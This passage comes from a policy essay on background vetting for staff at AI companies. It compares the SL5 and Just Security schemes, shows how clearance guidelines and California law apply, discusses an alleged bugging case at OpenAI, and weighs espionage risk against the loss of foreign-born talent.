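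Staff at tier SenL-3 and above report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 and above also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 also accept restrictions after they leave the company. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. The company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest, whereas cleared contractors submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

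The plans differ most in how they treat ordinary staff. A recruiter at an AI company would have little to disclose under the Just Security proposal, but under SL5 would give the employer a packet modelled on a form that asks about drugs, debts and relatives. That seems hard to justify for someone with no access to the models. SL5 is more convincing for staff with the most access, because requiring them to work in pairs and limiting their access protects the weights even if the vetting has missed something.

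Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough. A company cannot search intelligence records, so its investigators may never learn that an employee's business partner works for a foreign ministry.

### Which guidelines suit a private employer

Neither plan sorts all thirteen guidelines by how well they would work without government backing. The guidelines about how employees handle systems and secrets transfer best, and those about private life transfer worst.

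| Guideline | Transfer to a company | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| K, handling protected information | Almost whole | The company owns the information and keeps the access logs |
| M, use of information technology | Almost whole | The same, though it needs clear rules on security research |
| L, outside activities | Almost whole | It resembles an ordinary conflict-of-interest policy |
| E, personal conduct | In part | Lying to the company matters; the catch-all condition invites prying |
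| F, financial considerations | In part | Debt can be a motive, and the company knows what its shares have paid |
| B, foreign influence | In part | The risk is real, but judges' presumptions would exclude too many people |
| J, criminal conduct | In part | Theft of secrets matters; state law limits the use of criminal records |
| H, drug involvement | In part | Impairment matters; California protects off-duty cannabis use |
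| G, alcohol consumption | Little | Ordinary discipline already covers drinking at work |
| C, foreign preference | Little | Foreign employees naturally have another allegiance |
| A, allegiance to the United States | Little | Only support for violence or sabotage is relevant |
| D, sexual behaviour | No | It has little to do with model weights |
| I, psychological conditions | No | The company would be judging its employees' health |

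A company that collected answers under the last two guidelines would also create a store of secrets that a foreign intelligence service could steal and use for blackmail.

Foreign influence is the most important factor in the Just Security proposal and the hardest to adapt. The article proposes deciding cases on a person's contacts and conduct, not their nationality. But under Guideline B as judges apply it, the materials scientist with parents in China lost his case although nobody criticised his conduct. If a company copied the presumption of affection and the "very heavy burden", it would almost automatically bar people with parents in China from its most sensitive work.

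The article's alternative for the middle group is the arms export rules' test for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, which include regular travel, business ties, and continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals. Under a literal reading, a weekly call to a mother in Shanghai is continuing contact with a Chinese national, so the test is not much less strict than Guideline B. A company could instead ask whether the employee has dealings with a foreign government, military or competing laboratory, and whether anybody abroad has asked about their work. Those questions would miss cases where a relative is under pressure but has not yet passed it on to the employee. Having staff work in pairs and limiting what one person can copy would give some protection in those cases.

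Foreign preference (Guideline C) is an odd choice for a scheme meant largely for foreign employees, because its warning signs are meant for people who claim American allegiance. A Canadian engineer, for example, has no choice but to travel on a Canadian passport. An undisclosed job offer from a foreign state laboratory is relevant, but Guideline L covers that kind of conflict better.

A company can judge financial vulnerability more easily than the government can. An AI company knows when it granted shares and what they paid, so it can tell whether an employee's sudden wealth came from the company. It would learn much less about an employee's debts unless it asked for credit reports, and highly paid staff may have no money trouble.

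The rule that doubt counts against the applicant should not be applied to a company's whole workforce. A contractor who is refused a clearance can take the case to a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, but an employee rejected under a company's own scheme would have no appeal unless the company created one, and might lose their job as well as their access. If the rejection was a mistake, moving the employee to less sensitive work would do much less harm.

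### What California law allows

Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits what they can learn about people in secret. An employer that has a third party prepare an investigative report on someone must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy. The duties that the Just Security article describes apply to outside reports, not to an employer's own questionnaire. The referee interviews in the SL5 plan would probably fall under the act if an outside firm carried them out.

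Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Sharing it would show a spy what had given them away, but it might also show an innocent engineer that the investigator had confused them with someone of the same name.

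The article suggests two solutions. Federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access, using the vetting help promised in NSPM-11. Congress could also override the state's procedural rules for a defined set of AI jobs. Either would make vetting easier, but an employee would find it very hard to contest a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. If the government makes the judgement, it should also provide a hearing like DOHA's.

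California's cannabis rule is a firmer obstacle. Employers there generally may not reject someone for using cannabis away from work unless the position involves a federal background investigation or security clearance, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Discrimination in Employment* (2024). CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, notes that employers may still forbid use and impairment on the job, but that they face limits on using cannabis offences they find in a criminal record.

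The exemption is narrower than that summary suggests, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 700* (2023) limits it to positions that require an investigation or clearance under the Defense Department's contractor security rules or another agency's equivalent. A "SenL-5 clearance" from the employer does not qualify. Federal help with vetting probably would not qualify a job either, unless a regulation required the investigation. A California company could therefore consider off-duty marijuana use for an engineer on a classified contract, but not for one who guards the weights of its commercial models.

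If a California company ran its own screen, the 150 staff out of 1,000 who refuse to give up marijuana would therefore keep their jobs, which would remove the largest input to the estimate. Most of the remaining losses would probably come from foreign ties, especially since the company's screen would also cover non-citizens.

### Espionage and the loss of talent

The argument for strict criteria is that foreign governments have a strong reason to steal AI models and can use employees to do it. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Once models can do AI research themselves, a stolen model could help a rival build the next one, so a dishonest person entrusted with a model might do more damage than a team of hackers.

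Public evidence of insider theft is weaker than the warnings about it. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that had examined AI laboratories' security in coordination with the State Department, told The Washington Times (2024) that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis". The article gave no cases, and the department said Gladstone's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views. The same month, Google and OpenAI were already screening staff more closely, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which relayed a Financial Times report.

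On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national. Prosecutors said that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia (Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026)). Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly said he would wait for his stock to vest.

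He is charged only with intercepting conversations and has pleaded not guilty. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government. But at the hearing where a judge released him on bond, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade secret material on his computer (The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). OpenAI had seen no sign that he took model weights or source code.

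If the allegations are true, his contacts and foreign accounts fall under Guideline B. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, he held a green card and had not finished becoming a citizen, so the ordinary clearance process would not have covered him. A company questionnaire could have included questions about these ties, but many honest Saudi engineers have a bank account at home and an acquaintance who wants them to return. His salary of $385,000 would have made debt an unlikely warning sign. A room search, camera footage and a rule about who could enter led to the arrest. The case is better evidence for monitoring and access controls than for adjudicating people's backgrounds.

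The argument against strict criteria is that American AI depends on the people those criteria would exclude. In 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university, slightly more than had one from an American university, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. All 11 researchers whom Meta named when it launched its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025)). These researchers can also find work elsewhere, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that China's AI industry now attracts people who, five or ten years ago, would have found few chances there to do leading research.

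Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, traced the careers of contributors to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. Of those who had worked in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The 80 contributors with an American affiliation were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China. Supporters of strict vetting can point to the expertise these people took with them, while opponents can point to what the US loses when it lets such people go.

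The sample cannot show how often researchers leave, because it is drawn from people who contributed to a Chinese company and largely omits those who stayed at American companies. CSET's broader group is a better guide. In September 2022, 87 percent of the leading researchers born or educated abroad were still at a US institution. That was before the recent growth of China's AI companies, and the figure does not show how many would have left if their employers had questioned them about their parents.

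The number of staff removed depends heavily on how many jobs the strict criteria cover. If 50 of 1,000 staff can copy model weights or disable safeguards, a compulsory denial rate of 10 percent would remove five people from those jobs, and the company could give them other work. If the criteria covered all 1,000 staff, the same rate would remove 100. The narrower scheme would not have covered the OpenAI engineer unless his job gave him that kind of access, so the company would still need to lock its conference rooms.
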